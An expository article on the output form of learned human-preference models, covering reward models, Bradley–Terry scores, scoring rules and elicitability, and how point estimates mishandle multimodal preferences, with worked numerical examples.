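# Whether designers can choose the form of a learned model of human preferences

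## What it means to choose the form of a preference model

A preference model is a learned model that predicts what people want, approve of or would choose. Engineers use them mainly to train other AI systems or to pick the best of several outputs. Preference models also have a larger role in AI alignment, the research field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, because a system meant to serve human values needs some representation of those values. In both uses, the model's output could take more than one form.

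In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture on training language models, Nathan Lambert shows two answers to the request "Write me a short poem about an optimistic goldfish", one from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one from ChatGPT. One poem is in neat rhyming couplets, and the other rhymes loosely and has a line about a three-second memory. Neither is correct or incorrect, though most readers will like one better. Suppose a preference model has to judge the couplets. It could return a number, say 3 on a scale from 1 to 5. It could return a distribution, in which 38% of readers would give the poem a 1, 40% a 5, and the rest something in between. Or it could return a question for the person who made the request, such as whether the poem is for a child or for an adult who finds nursery rhymes cloying.

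All three replies could rest on the same evidence. They differ in form, or output type, which is the kind of object a preference model returns. Form is separate from content, which is what people want according to the model (couplets, brevity, a joke), and from accuracy, which is how well the predictions match what people go on to choose. A model can get the average rating exactly right without showing that readers split into two camps. A full distribution can express more than a single number, including that split, but every figure in it could still be wrong.

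### One value or a spread

Suppose 100 readers rate the couplets, and 38 give a 1, 9 a 2, 6 a 3, 7 a 4 and 40 a 5. A model that has learned these proportions can return a probability for each rating, and together these probabilities form its predictive distribution. A single value used to summarize the distribution is called a point estimate. The mean is 3.02, the median is 3, and the mode (the most common rating) is 5, so the choice of point estimate determines whether the poem looks middling or excellent. The distribution is also multimodal, meaning that it has more than one peak, in this case one at each end of the scale. The mean falls between the peaks, close to a rating that only 6 of the 100 readers gave.

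Spread of this kind has three possible sources, and the bare percentages look alike whichever is at work.

- **Disagreement:** people differ. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the everyday case of a detailed answer that one user prefers and another considers too verbose.
- **Noise:** one person answers inconsistently. An annotator, the person who judges outputs for the training data, may pick one poem before lunch and the other after it.
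- **Ignorance:** the model lacks evidence, perhaps because its training data held few poems.

More data of the right sort reduces ignorance, and asking the same person the same question several times averages out noise. Neither removes disagreement, because the readers themselves differ, but the model may be able to predict it if given more information about them. Researchers use the term hidden context for anything that affects people's judgements but is missing from the model's input, such as who is judging. A model that is given the poem but not who is reading it can represent differences between readers only as spread.

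Researchers dispute how much of the spread in real preference data is disagreement. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) draws on earlier work which found that disagreement on many subjective tasks is reproducible, so it trains an AI judge to predict the whole distribution of human judgements. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) lists ambiguous wording, subjective interpretation and plural values as causes of disagreement, all of which a single correct label would hide. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) is more sceptical. It argues that some labels express a stable preference, some a weak one that depends on context, and some no preference at all, because the annotator had to click something. If so, even a model that perfectly predicted the distribution of clicks could be a poor guide to what people want.

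The three sources also don't divide the cases quite cleanly. *Value uncertainty*, an essay on what it means to be unsure of someone's values, describes a woman who values both maximising welfare and absolute respect for rights. She knows her own values fully, but they conflict. Her answers might split much as a divided crowd's would, and an observer could easily mistake the conflict for noise or look for the one value she "really" has.

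### A separate reward model

A preference model is usually a separate model, called a reward model, that engineers train to score outputs so that they can use the scores to train or select another system. Reward models are part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method used to train OpenAI's InstructGPT. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. Engineers take a language model already trained on a large body of text and train it further on answers written by people. Annotators then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, which is much easier than writing an ideal answer, and engineers fit the reward model to the comparisons. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model towards answers with higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

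Comparisons become scores by way of the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. In it the chance that A is preferred to B depends on the difference of their scores. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook with the same title as the survey, gives two equivalent versions. With r(A) and r(B) for the scores,

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))]

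If the couplets score 2 and the looser poem scores 1, the chance that a reader prefers the couplets is exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(1)), which is 7.39 / 10.11, or about 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same 73%, because only the gap between the scores matters. The gap can also be calculated from readers' choices. If 73 readers in 100 pick the couplets, the gap that fits best is the natural logarithm of 73/27, which is almost exactly 1. If 50 pick them, the gap is zero.

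A standard reward model therefore does yield a probability, but its form has to be judged against a particular question. One probability is the complete predictive distribution for which of two poems a reader will pick, if ties aren't allowed, but the score of 2 is only a point estimate of how much readers value the couplets, with no measure of uncertainty. The 73% is also ambiguous, because it could describe 73 firm admirers of the couplets and 27 firm opponents, or 100 readers who would each pick the couplets about three times in four. According to *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), disagreement narrows the gap between two scores when it should show as uncertainty.

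Designers choose much of a preference model's form. They choose the head, the last part of the network, which turns its internal representation into the output. In LLaMA 7B, an open language model from Meta, that representation is a list of 4,096 numbers, according to Liu and colleagues. The usual head multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the products to get one score. Lambert gives code for a model that uses the same kind of head with three outputs to grade each step of a chain of reasoning as correct, neutral or incorrect. Designers also choose the loss, the penalty for wrong predictions that training reduces, and the answers annotators can give. Some interfaces offer five options including a tie, while an early one for Claude had eight points and no tie, so annotators had to favor one response.

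Training sets the weights in both the head and the network beneath it. The model learns how much rhyme should count from the comparisons, not from a number an engineer enters. It also learns unwanted patterns from them, such as scoring long answers higher.

### Probabilities over utility functions

In theoretical work, the preference model is often part of the agent that acts. A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the person prefers. The agent assigns a probability to each utility function the person might have and revises these probabilities as it observes what the person does. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, is a closely related practical method.

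To revise anything, the agent needs a rule that connects utilities to choices. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the most common one, Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β × its expected utility). At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows they choose the best option more reliably. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with expected utilities in place of the scores.

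Suppose the agent considers two candidates equally likely. In the first, the reader values the couplets one unit above the looser poem, and in the second, one unit below. The reader picks the couplets. That choice had a 73% chance under the first candidate and a 27% chance under the second, so Bayes' rule raises the probability of the first from 50% to 73%. A second such choice would raise it to 88%.

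Here the designers write the range of candidate utility functions, the starting probabilities and the choice rule, and the agent learns the revised probabilities. The form is a distribution from the outset, and it represents the agent's ignorance about which utility function the person has. What the agent can learn depends on the parts the designers wrote. If no candidate has the reader enjoying couplets for children and disliking them for adults, no number of observations will add one that does. The choice rule matters as much, because it determines how the agent interprets behaviour. In an example from *Value uncertainty*, Alice leaves her studying until the last minute, which could mean that she values being stressed or that she gives too little weight to the future.

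A distribution over utility functions still contains point estimates, because each candidate function gives every outcome exactly one number. Von Neumann and Morgenstern (1947) gave the classic justification for using a single number. They proved that if a person's preferences satisfy a few axioms, including that the person can compare any two options and that the comparisons never run in a circle, then one utility function represents those preferences. Lambert argues that essentially none of the axioms hold for the preferences that RLHF collects, which drift and depend on framing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues focus on comparability. Where a person's values do not reduce to one scale, they suggest alternatives other than a probability distribution, such as utilities that are vectors (one number for each value) or intervals.

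### A concept inside a general predictor

A general predictor is a model trained to predict many kinds of data, such as a language model that predicts the next word of any text. It may represent human preferences without having a separate part for them, since what people want helps to explain what they write. *Alignment By Default*, an essay on whether AI might learn human values without special effort, describes the extreme case of a simulation of every molecule in a group of humans. The simulation would predict all their behaviour and so would contain their values, but someone would have to specify where those values were in order to use them. Real networks cannot model every molecule, so they have to summarise. The essay estimates a chance of about 70% that a broad class of systems trained for prediction end up with a simple internal representation of human values.

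The same essay then concedes that "we don't even know the type signature" of what one would be looking for. A type signature is a programmer's term for the kinds of object a function takes in and gives out, so the concession is precisely about form. Neither a score for each outcome nor a set of probabilities over utility functions need be what is in the network. (John Wentworth and John Maxwell argued at length in 2020 over how hard it would be to locate such a concept.)

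Designers of a general predictor write the architecture and the prediction objective, and they select the data. Training determines whether the network represents preferences compactly, and in what form. Designers can add a readout later. *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings* (2023) describes one: the researchers prompted language models, took their internal representations, compressed these to a few dimensions and fitted a simple classifier for human utility. When they kept only one dimension, the readout was one number per example, regardless of what else the network represented. A readout can also be a sentence in a prompt. Engineers often prompt a language model to judge between two answers, and a widely used prompt that Lambert reproduces includes an instruction to end with A, B or a tie. Editing that line to request percentages changes the output type immediately, without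 changing the network's weights.

These places overlap in practice. Engineers usually make a reward model by replacing the last layer of a pretrained language model with a new head, so most reward models are built on a general predictor.

### Four questions about the choice

Choosing the form of a preference model can mean four different things, so the general question of whether designers can do it has no useful answer.

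1. **Can designers choose the output type?** Giving a head five outputs in place of one takes a line of code. What the five numbers come to mean depends on the loss.
2. **Can the data fill it?** Single ratings from anonymous annotators can teach a model what share of readers would give a 5, yet leave open whether the spread is disagreement or noise. There is some encouraging evidence: *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports a reward model whose outputs have several peaks more often on examples where human raters disagree. But Liu and colleagues consider the problem of valid uncertainty estimates for RLHF, with its varied annotators and its selectively collected comparisons, largely open.
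3. **Does the choice reach inside a general predictor?** A new head or a new prompt fixes what comes out. The internal representation might have the same form, or a different one that the readout flattens.
4. **Does it matter for decisions?** A program that generates ten poems and keeps the one with the highest mean score will keep the same poem whether or not it also receives the full distributions. The extra information can change the result if the program may ask the user a question, offer two poems, or use a lower confidence bound, a cautious score equal to the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation.

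## How the training loss sets the output type

A head with one output returns a number however engineers train it, but the loss determines what that number represents. Designers write the loss, which is the best argument that they choose a preference model's form. Statisticians developed this argument for forecasts of quantities such as asset prices. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) objects to asking forecasters for one number and then grading it by any convenient error measure, because different numbers score best under different measures. A forecaster who doesn't know the measure has to guess whether to report a mean, a median or something else. Training a network removes this ambiguity because it adjusts the weights to lower one particular loss.

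### What each loss rewards

Suppose five raters score an answer 1, 1, 1, 5 and 5, and a model must return a single number x for it. Under squared error, the penalty for each rater is the square of the gap between x and that rater's score. The average penalty is

[3(1 − x)² + 2(5 − x)²] / 5 = x² − 5.2x + 10.6 = (x − 2.6)² + 3.84

The first term on the right is zero when x is 2.6, the mean of the ratings. The second is the variance of the ratings, which does not depend on x. For any set of ratings, the average squared error is likewise the variance plus the squared distance between x and the mean. A model that minimises squared error therefore outputs the mean, even without an explicit instruction to calculate it.

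Absolute error is the size of the gap, not squared. Moving x slightly above 1 takes it further from three raters and closer to two, so the average penalty rises, and the best report is 1, the median. Pinball loss penalizes reports that are too high at one rate and reports that are too low at another. The best report is then a quantile, the value that a chosen share of ratings fall at or below. For the 90% quantile, the penalty is 0.1 per point too high and 0.9 per point too low. A report of 1 is four points too low for two of the five raters, for an average penalty of 1.44. A report of 5 is four points too high for the other three, but the average penalty is only 0.24, so the best report is 5. Zero-one loss gives a penalty of 1 for any report that doesn't match the rating exactly. Reporting 1 misses two raters, reporting 5 misses three, and reporting 2.6 misses all five, so the best report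 is the mode, which is also 1.

Log loss asks for probabilities in place of a single rating. The penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rating that turned up. To see what it rewards, take only the question of whether a rater gives a 5, and let q be the true share who do. A model that reports p has an average loss of

−q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

which is lowest where q/p equals (1 − q)/(1 − p), and that happens only at p = q. With q at 40%, an honest report of 40% costs 0.67 on average, and a report of 10% costs 0.98. With five ratings in place of two outcomes, the same reasoning leads to the full set of proportions.

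Log loss is a proper scoring rule, a loss that is lowest on average when the model reports its true probabilities. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) call a rule strictly proper when no other report does as well. The Brier score, squared error applied to probabilities, is also strictly proper. Both scores are commonly used outside machine learning. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), the forecasting site Good Judgment Open grades its forecasters by the Brier score, and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

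| Loss | Penalty when the rating is y | Best report | For ratings 1, 1, 1, 5, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | (x − y)² | Mean | 2.6 |
| Absolute error | Distance from x to y | Median | 1 |
| Pinball loss at level α | α per point too low, 1 − α per point too high | α-quantile | 5 at α = 0.9 |
| Zero-one loss | 0 if x equals y, otherwise 1 | Mode of a discrete answer | 1 |
| Log loss, five free probabilities | −ln p(y) | Whole distribution | 60% for 1, 40% for 5 |
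| Log loss, Gaussian | −ln of the density at y | Best-fitting Gaussian | Mean 2.6, standard deviation 1.96 |

Widening a model's head does not by itself make the model learn the distribution of ratings. Suppose a head has five outputs that add up to 100%, and it is trained by squared error on the average rating they imply. If 60% of people give a 1 and 40% give a 5, the correct output implies an average of 2.6. An output of 40% for a 2 and 60% for a 3 implies the same average, so it has the same loss, even though it gives no probability to a 5. The model's output has the form of a distribution, but training fits only its mean to the ratings.

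The same care applies to grading a finished model. Gneiting simulated 100,000 forecasts of a volatile asset price by three forecasters: a statistician who knew the process behind the prices and reported the true mean, an optimist who always said 5, and a pessimist who always said 0.05. The statistician won easily on squared error, but the pessimist won on absolute error, with 0.96 to the statistician's 0.97, and the optimist won on relative error (the miss as a fraction of the forecast). The statistician still knew the most but had reported the wrong property for the last two measures. A reward model trained to report means could likewise lose to an inferior one if the benchmark rewards medians.

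### The family of distributions

In the last row of the table, the loss is strictly proper but the result is still misleading. A Gaussian, or bell curve, has two parameters, its mean and its standard deviation. Suppose engineers train a head to output those two numbers, using log loss on the five ratings. The best fit has a mean of 2.6 and a standard deviation of about 1.96 (the square root of 3.84). Both figures describe the ratings correctly, but the curve peaks at 2.6, a rating nobody gave. It also puts 38% of its probability between 2 and 4, where there are no ratings, and almost a third below 1 or above 5, outside the scale.

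Log loss found the best member of the family of distributions the designers chose, but that family contained only single-peaked curves. *Regression-aware Inference with LLMs* (Lukasik, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2024) states that log loss recovers the true distribution when nothing restricts the distributions the model can express, a condition that isn't met here. A designer who wants a distribution therefore needs to choose its family as carefully as the loss.

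Squared error also assumes a family of distributions. If engineers fix the width of a Gaussian, its log loss equals squared error times one constant plus another, so a plain squared-error head is a Gaussian head that outputs only the mean. A family made of two bell curves could put one at each end of the scale, but it would need a minimum width. Otherwise the curve over the three ratings of exactly 1 could become ever narrower and taller, and the loss would fall without limit. Five free probabilities fit these ratings exactly, but nothing in that family marks a 4 as closer to a 5 than a 1 is. Engineers have built reward models with Gaussian, quantile and diffusion heads, which have different tradeoffs of this kind.

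### Leaving the choice until after training

A model that returns a full distribution lets designers choose a point estimate later. Language models return one because developers train them with log loss to assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). When an engineer prompts a language model to rate a review from 1 to 5, the probabilities of the five digits form a distribution over ratings. The engineer usually keeps only the most likely digit, which is the best choice under zero-one loss but under few other losses.

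Lukasik and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a product review's rating and assigns 30% probability to one star, 30% to three and 40% to five. The most likely answer, the mode, is 5. The median, 3, minimizes the expected absolute error, and the mean, 3.2, minimizes the expected squared error. They tested these ways of choosing an answer on Google's PaLM-2 models with Amazon reviews. Using the median instead of the ordinary output reduced the average error only slightly, from 0.495 to 0.474 stars for the smallest model and from 0.294 to 0.291 for the largest. Larger models sometimes concentrate their probability on one answer, which makes the mean, median and mode nearly the same.

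The readout matters more when the model has to choose between two answers. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) had four language models judge pairs of answers from two standard test sets. Decisions based on the mean were more accurate than decisions based on the mode in 92 of 120 comparisons. Much of the difference came from ties. When Llama-3.1-8B scored each answer separately on a scale from 1 to 9, the modes were equal for 35% of the pairs in RewardBench, one of the test sets. On those pairs, the means still picked the answer that people preferred 69% of the time. Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, also find that scoring from the whole distribution usually works better than taking the most likely score.

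These results are good evidence that using only the most likely digit discards useful information. They are much weaker evidence about whether the spread in a judge's output matches the spread among people. Each RewardBench pair has one preferred answer, and for the MT-Bench accuracy figures, Wang and colleagues kept only the 1,132 of 1,814 comparisons on which the human judges were unanimous. The spread also depends on the prompt. Asking Llama to give a short explanation before scoring reduced the average standard deviation on RewardBench from 0.101 to 0.060 (with scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1) and the accuracy of the mean from 79.3% to 72.7%, even though the human preferences were the same. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model commits to one line of reasoning and loses its initial uncertainty.

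### What no loss can elicit

Every property discussed so far has a matching loss. Statisticians call a property of a distribution elicitable if some loss on single observations has its lowest expected value only when the property is reported correctly. The idea goes back to Kent Osband's 1985 work, and the term comes from Lambert, Pennock and Shoham in 2008 (not the Lambert who wrote the RLHF textbook). Some properties that a designer might want are not elicitable, and a simple test identifies many of them.

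A loss can elicit a property only if the property has convex level sets, meaning that any mixture of two distributions with the same value of the property also has that value. To see why, suppose some loss elicits the property and a report t is correct for each of two crowds of raters. In each crowd, no report has a lower average loss than t. When the crowds are pooled, the average loss of any report is a weighted average of its losses in the two crowds, so still no report has a lower average loss than t, and t must be correct for the pooled crowd. Gneiting gives this condition as a theorem and credits Osband for it.

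A loss can elicit a statistic on its own only if mixing two crowds with the same value of that statistic always preserves the value. The mean meets this condition, since if two crowds both average 3, so does any mixture of them. Variance does not, because a crowd that unanimously gives a 1 and another that unanimously gives a 5 both have zero variance, but pooling three raters from the first with two from the second gives a variance of 3.84. Any loss that made zero the best report for both unanimous crowds would also make zero a best report for the pooled crowd, so no loss elicits the variance alone.

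The number of peaks fails on the same example, because each unanimous crowd has one peak and the pooled crowd has two. Pooling can also reduce the number of peaks. A crowd split evenly between 1 and 3 has two peaks, as does one split evenly between 2 and 4, but an equal mixture of them is flat from 1 to 4. So engineers can't train a model directly on individual ratings to report the number of peaks. A loss on single ratings that rewarded the answer "one" for every unanimous crowd would also reward it for the pooled crowd, which has two peaks. This is a problem because one of the first things a user of a preference model might ask is whether people fall into camps.

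A model can still learn the variance and the number of peaks indirectly. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017), a thesis on financial forecasting, describes how the variance becomes elicitable as part of a pair. A model can learn the mean rating, 2.6, and the mean of the squared ratings, 10.6, each by squared error, and then the variance is 10.6 − 2.6² = 3.84. The Gaussian head learned the variance for the same reason. The mixture test no longer applies because the two unanimous crowds have the same variance but different means, so the correct pair of numbers differs between them. For the number of peaks, the general method is to learn the whole distribution with a proper scoring rule and then count its peaks. The result depends on the family of distributions used, since a single Gaussian always has one peak.

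Some simpler questions can also replace the count. Suppose a model must answer yes or no to "do more than 30% of raters give this a 5?" The penalty is 0.3 for a yes when the rater gives something else and 0.7 for a no when the rater gives a 5. Yes then has the lower expected penalty exactly when the share is above 30%. A second model can learn to answer the same question about a rating of 1, and two yeses reveal the split among the five raters. An abstract from Caltech's *Bray Theory Workshop* gives the exact condition for properties with finitely many values when there are also finitely many possible outcomes. The condition is stricter than the mixture test, but a threshold on a single proportion satisfies it.

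Passing the mixture test doesn't guarantee that a suitable loss exists, and the mode is the standard counterexample. On a five-point scale, zero-one loss elicits the mode. But if raters can move a slider to any position, the chance that a rater lands on any exact position, such as 2.6, is zero, so zero-one loss gives every report the same expected loss. Gneiting did not know in 2009 whether some other loss would work. Heinrich proved in 2014 that none does if every density is allowed. His proof does not carry over to densities with a single peak, but Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler (2021), in *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?*, gave a different proof that covers them, even when the densities are continuous.

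Their argument starts from ratings spread evenly along part of the slider. Adding a tiny bump at one point makes that point the mode, and adding it at another point instead moves the mode there. The two distributions are almost the same, so any report has almost the same average loss under both. As the bumps shrink, the loss therefore has to treat the two points alike. Applying this to every stretch of the slider shows that the loss must treat all reports alike, so it can't reward the correct one. *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval* (Dearborn and Frongillo, 2018) shows that the mode, unlike the variance, also can't be computed from a small set of other well-behaved trainable statistics.

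In practice, a designer can approximate the mode by counting a report as a hit whenever it is close enough to the rating, for example within a quarter of a point. The best report is then the middle of the half-point interval that contains the most ratings. For a smooth distribution, this approaches the mode as the tolerance shrinks. But the designer has to choose the tolerance, and if the distribution has two peaks of similar height, a different choice could move the best report to the other end of the scale.

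### One probability, two questions

The standard reward model shows that a loss can elicit a full probability distribution for one question but very little about another. *Patterning in Practice* (2026), which studies how reward models pick up biases, writes its loss as −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻), where r⁺ and r⁻ are the scores of the chosen and rejected answers and σ converts their difference into a Bradley–Terry probability. This is log loss, which is strictly proper for the question of which answer wins.

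Training on comparisons instead of ratings can reverse the ranking of two answers, even when the raters and their opinions are the same. Suppose our five raters score answer A at 1, 1, 1, 5 and 5, and all give answer B a 2. A model trained on these ratings with squared error scores A at 2.6 and B at 2, so it ranks A higher. If the raters instead compare the two answers, and each picks the one they scored higher, three of the five pick B. The Bradley–Terry gap that fits best is then ln(60/40), or about 0.41 in favour of B. The score learned from comparisons is therefore neither the mean nor the median of the ratings people would give.

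A third answer, C, has scores of 1, 1, 1, 3 and 3 and also loses to B by three to two. If annotators compare A and C only with B, the two get equal scores, although two of the raters think far more highly of A. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) argues more generally that pooling comparisons from many people produces a single score that reflects an aggregation rule rather than a neutral human preference, and that this rule depends on both the loss and how engineers sampled the comparisons. Designers who adopt the Bradley–Terry loss are therefore choosing a way to combine people's preferences, even if they don't intend to.

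### Short of the ideal

All these results describe a model that perfectly minimises its average loss over unlimited ratings, whereas real training minimises the average over the ratings engineers have. If a model can set the probability of each of the five ratings freely and has only the five raters to learn from, it gets the lowest log loss by giving 60% to a rating of 1, 40% to a rating of 5 and nothing to the rest. If a sixth rater then gives a 3, the log loss on that rating is infinite.

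Engineers guard against this with regularisation, which discourages extreme fits. A simple version adds one imaginary rating at every level, which changes the proportions to 40%, 10%, 10%, 10% and 30%. Every rating the sixth rater could give now has a nonzero probability, but the reported distribution reflects the engineers' choice as well as the raters' scores, and its mean has moved from 2.6 to 2.8. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, warns that the usual regularisation methods pull predicted probabilities towards the middle. He also shows the effect of weighting some errors more heavily than others, as one step in his case for leaving such weights out of training. If missing a 5 is penalised twice as heavily as a false alarm, the best report for a true share of 40% is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.6), or 57%, so a program that treats the output as a probability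 will overestimate the share of 5s.

More data brings the model closer to its training distribution, which may not be the one that matters. The reward model in *Patterning in Practice* learned to exploit surface cues because those cues predicted people's choices in its training data, and log loss is meant to reward accurate prediction. Training with log loss on better data also can't teach a model how uncertain to be about its own probabilities, because no proper scoring rule exists for that kind of second-order report.

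Imperfect training also makes it less certain that quantities the designer later computes from the distribution will be right, even with a proper loss. In principle, a model trained with log loss learns the right distribution and therefore the right mean. *TRACT* (2025) reports that the mean computed from a language model fine-tuned with log loss can still have a large squared error. Log loss depends only on the probability the model gave to the rating that occurred, so when the rating is 5, a model that wrongly expects a 4 can receive the same penalty as one that wrongly expects a 1. One remedy is to train the model on the squared error of the mean. Used alone, this brings back the problem with the five-output head, which had the right mean but a distribution that could otherwise take any shape.

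Even two strictly proper losses can rank two flawed models differently. *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions* (2017) cites a result by Andrew Patton showing this for losses that elicit the same property, and the difference can persist however much data there is. Suppose 10% of raters give an answer a 5, and one model predicts 0% while another predicts 30%. The Brier score ranks the first model higher because its prediction is off by 10 percentage points rather than 20. Log loss ranks the second higher because the first model's loss becomes infinite once any rater gives a 5.

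## Preferences with several peaks and what a point estimate loses

Suppose 60% of a system's users want a 100-word answer and 40% want a 900-word answer. A model trained with squared error to predict the ideal length would output the mean, 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 900 = 420 words, which no user wants. The uncertainty is multimodal, with one peak at each length. The peaks can come from differences between groups of users, or from a single unfamiliar user who might want either length.

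### The average of two right answers

The classic example of this failure comes from robotics. Bishop (1994), in *Mixture Density Networks*, studied an arm with two links, 0.8 and 0.2 units long, joined at an elbow. Controlling the arm requires finding the two joint angles that put the hand on a given target. Some targets have two solutions, one with the elbow up and one with it down. Bishop trained networks on 1,000 random examples to minimize squared error. For targets with two solutions, the networks output roughly the average of the two, which always straightens the arm, so the hand overshoots to the edge of its reach. Larger networks did no better. The root-mean-square error over all targets was 0.0578, about 6% of the arm's full length.

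Bishop's remedy was a mixture density network, which outputs a weight, a centre and a width for each of several bell curves. The weighted sum of the curves is its predictive distribution. With two curves over two joint angles, the network needs eight outputs, because each curve has one weight, one width and a centre with two coordinates. Bishop trained this network with log loss, and the error fell to 0.0053. The designer has to supply at least as many curves as there are solutions, but a few extra curves did no noticeable harm in Bishop's experiments, because training can shrink their weights.

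A program that needs one answer from such a network can take the centre of the curve with the largest weight, which isn't always the highest point of the distribution. Suppose 60% of users want short answers, with ideal lengths averaging 100 words and a standard deviation of 40, while the other 40% have ideals averaging 900 words with a standard deviation of 20. A bell curve's height is proportional to its weight divided by its standard deviation, so the peak at 900 is a third higher and is the mode, although more users are near 100.

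A robot arm can reach its target with its elbow up or down, so either solution works, but a 100-word answer still leaves 40% of users with something they didn't want. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) simulates annotators with conflicting preferences. In one experiment, an annotator who likes iced coffee makes 40% of the comparisons and another who likes hot coffee makes 60%, with no record of who made which. A model fitted as if one person had made them all learned to serve lukewarm coffee. The researchers found the same effect in a language model when one simulated annotator favoured sentences of up to 20 tokens and another favoured 30 to 50. The model wrote many more medium-length sentences than would suit either annotator.

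When a single simulated annotator liked both short and long sentences but not medium ones, the same method learned two peaks. So the method could represent two peaks, and the failure came from assuming that one person had made all the comparisons.

### What an error costs

Whether 420 words is a bad answer depends on how users react to an answer that isn't their ideal length. Suppose first that users are satisfied only by answers within 150 words of their ideal. An answer of 420 words is 320 words too long for one group and 480 too short for the other, so it satisfies nobody. An answer of 100 words satisfies 60% of users, and no single length does better.

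Now suppose that dissatisfaction grows with the square of the error. The average cost of a length x is

0.6(x − 100)² + 0.4(x − 900)² = (x − 420)² + 153,600

which is lowest at 420. The compromise gives everyone a moderately bad answer, and under this cost that is better than giving 40% of users a terrible one.

| How a miss counts | 100 words | 420 words | 900 words | Best single length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
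| Content within 150 words (share content) | 60% | 0% | 40% | 100 |
| Cost equal to the error (average) | 320 | 384 | 480 | 100 |
| Cost equal to the squared error (average) | 256,000 | 153,600 | 384,000 | 420 |

The best single length depends on whether each extra word of error does more or less harm than the one before. If it does more, the best length lies somewhere between the two ideals. If it does less, the best length is one of the ideals, because the first words of error do the most harm. Even when a compromise is best, it may not be the mean. If harm grows with the cube of the error, the best length is about 460. If users tolerate errors of up to 450 words, any length from 450 to 550 satisfies everybody, but the mean of 420 is too short for the 40% who want the longer length.

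A designer who trains a model by squared error on ideal lengths and then uses its output as the answer assumes that users' annoyance grows with the square of the error in length. This assumption is especially doubtful for tasks with a clear point of failure, such as a summary that has to fit on a phone screen.

### Averaging utilities instead of ideals

The 420 words came from averaging the users' ideal lengths. A designer can average their utility functions instead, which may give a very different result. With the 150-word tolerance, users who want short answers get a utility of 1 from anything up to 250 words and 0 from anything longer. The others get 1 from 750 to 1,050 words and 0 elsewhere. The weighted average of the two functions is 0.6 up to 250 words, 0 between 250 and 750, and 0.4 from 750 to 1,050. This average keeps both peaks and correctly gives a 420-word answer a utility of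 0.

For one risk-neutral choice, with no chance to learn more, this mean utility function is all a decision-maker needs. Let the candidate utility functions u₁, u₂, … have probabilities p₁, p₂, …, and let q(o | a) be the chance that option a leads to outcome o, whichever utility function is the right one. A risk-neutral decision-maker ranks options by their expected utility, which is

Σᵢ pᵢ Σₒ q(o | a) uᵢ(o) = Σₒ q(o | a) [Σᵢ pᵢ uᵢ(o)] = Σₒ q(o | a) ū(o)

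The first equality only changes the order of addition, and the second defines ū as the mean utility function in the square brackets. The probabilities pᵢ now appear only inside ū. Any two distributions with the same ū therefore give the same ranking of options, even if one has a single peak and the other has ten. *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (2012), which deals with utility functions built from overlapping parts, starts from this rule and then considers what changes when the program can ask questions.

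The proof also assumes that all the utilities are on a common scale. Boutilier (2003) points out that decisions based on an average over utility functions depend on exactly how each function is written. Doubling every number in someone's utility function doesn't change their choices, so the choices alone can't fix its scale. But if the designer doubles the function of the users who want long answers, 900 words scores 0.8 and beats 100 words at 0.6. (Adding a constant to one group's function doesn't change the ranking here, because it raises every option equally.) Someone has to decide that one contented user counts as much as another. A full distribution over utility functions depends on that decision just as much as the mean does.

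### What asking first is worth

Now let the program ask "short or long?" before it answers, at a cost of 0.1 for the delay and annoyance. Once it has the reply it can satisfy everyone, so asking first is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, against 0.6 for answering straight away. *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019) gives the general formula for the expected value of information of a question:

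Σᵣ P(r) × (best expected utility after reply r) − (best expected utility now)

In the example this is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, so the question is worth asking if the loss from asking it is less than 0.4.

The mean utility function is not enough to calculate the value of asking first. Suppose that in a second population every user is content with a short answer on 60% of occasions and a long one on 40%, and can't predict which it will be. The mean utilities are again 0.6 and 0.4, but asking now provides no information, so asking first is worth only 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. The two populations have the same ū but call for opposite decisions, so no formula based on ū alone could be right for both. The earlier proof required an option's outcome to be independent of which utility function is right, so it doesn't cover asking first, which leads to 100 words for some users and 900 for others. The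 off-switch argument, that a machine unsure of what a person wants can gain by letting that person stop it, relies on the same dependence.

A question is useful only if some reply would change the program's choice. If users answer "short or long?" correctly 80% of the time, asking raises the expected utility from 0.6 to 0.8 before subtracting the penalty for asking, so it is still worthwhile. If they answer correctly only 60% of the time, then after a reply of "long" the two lengths are equally likely to be right, and the program does no better by asking than by always serving 100 words.

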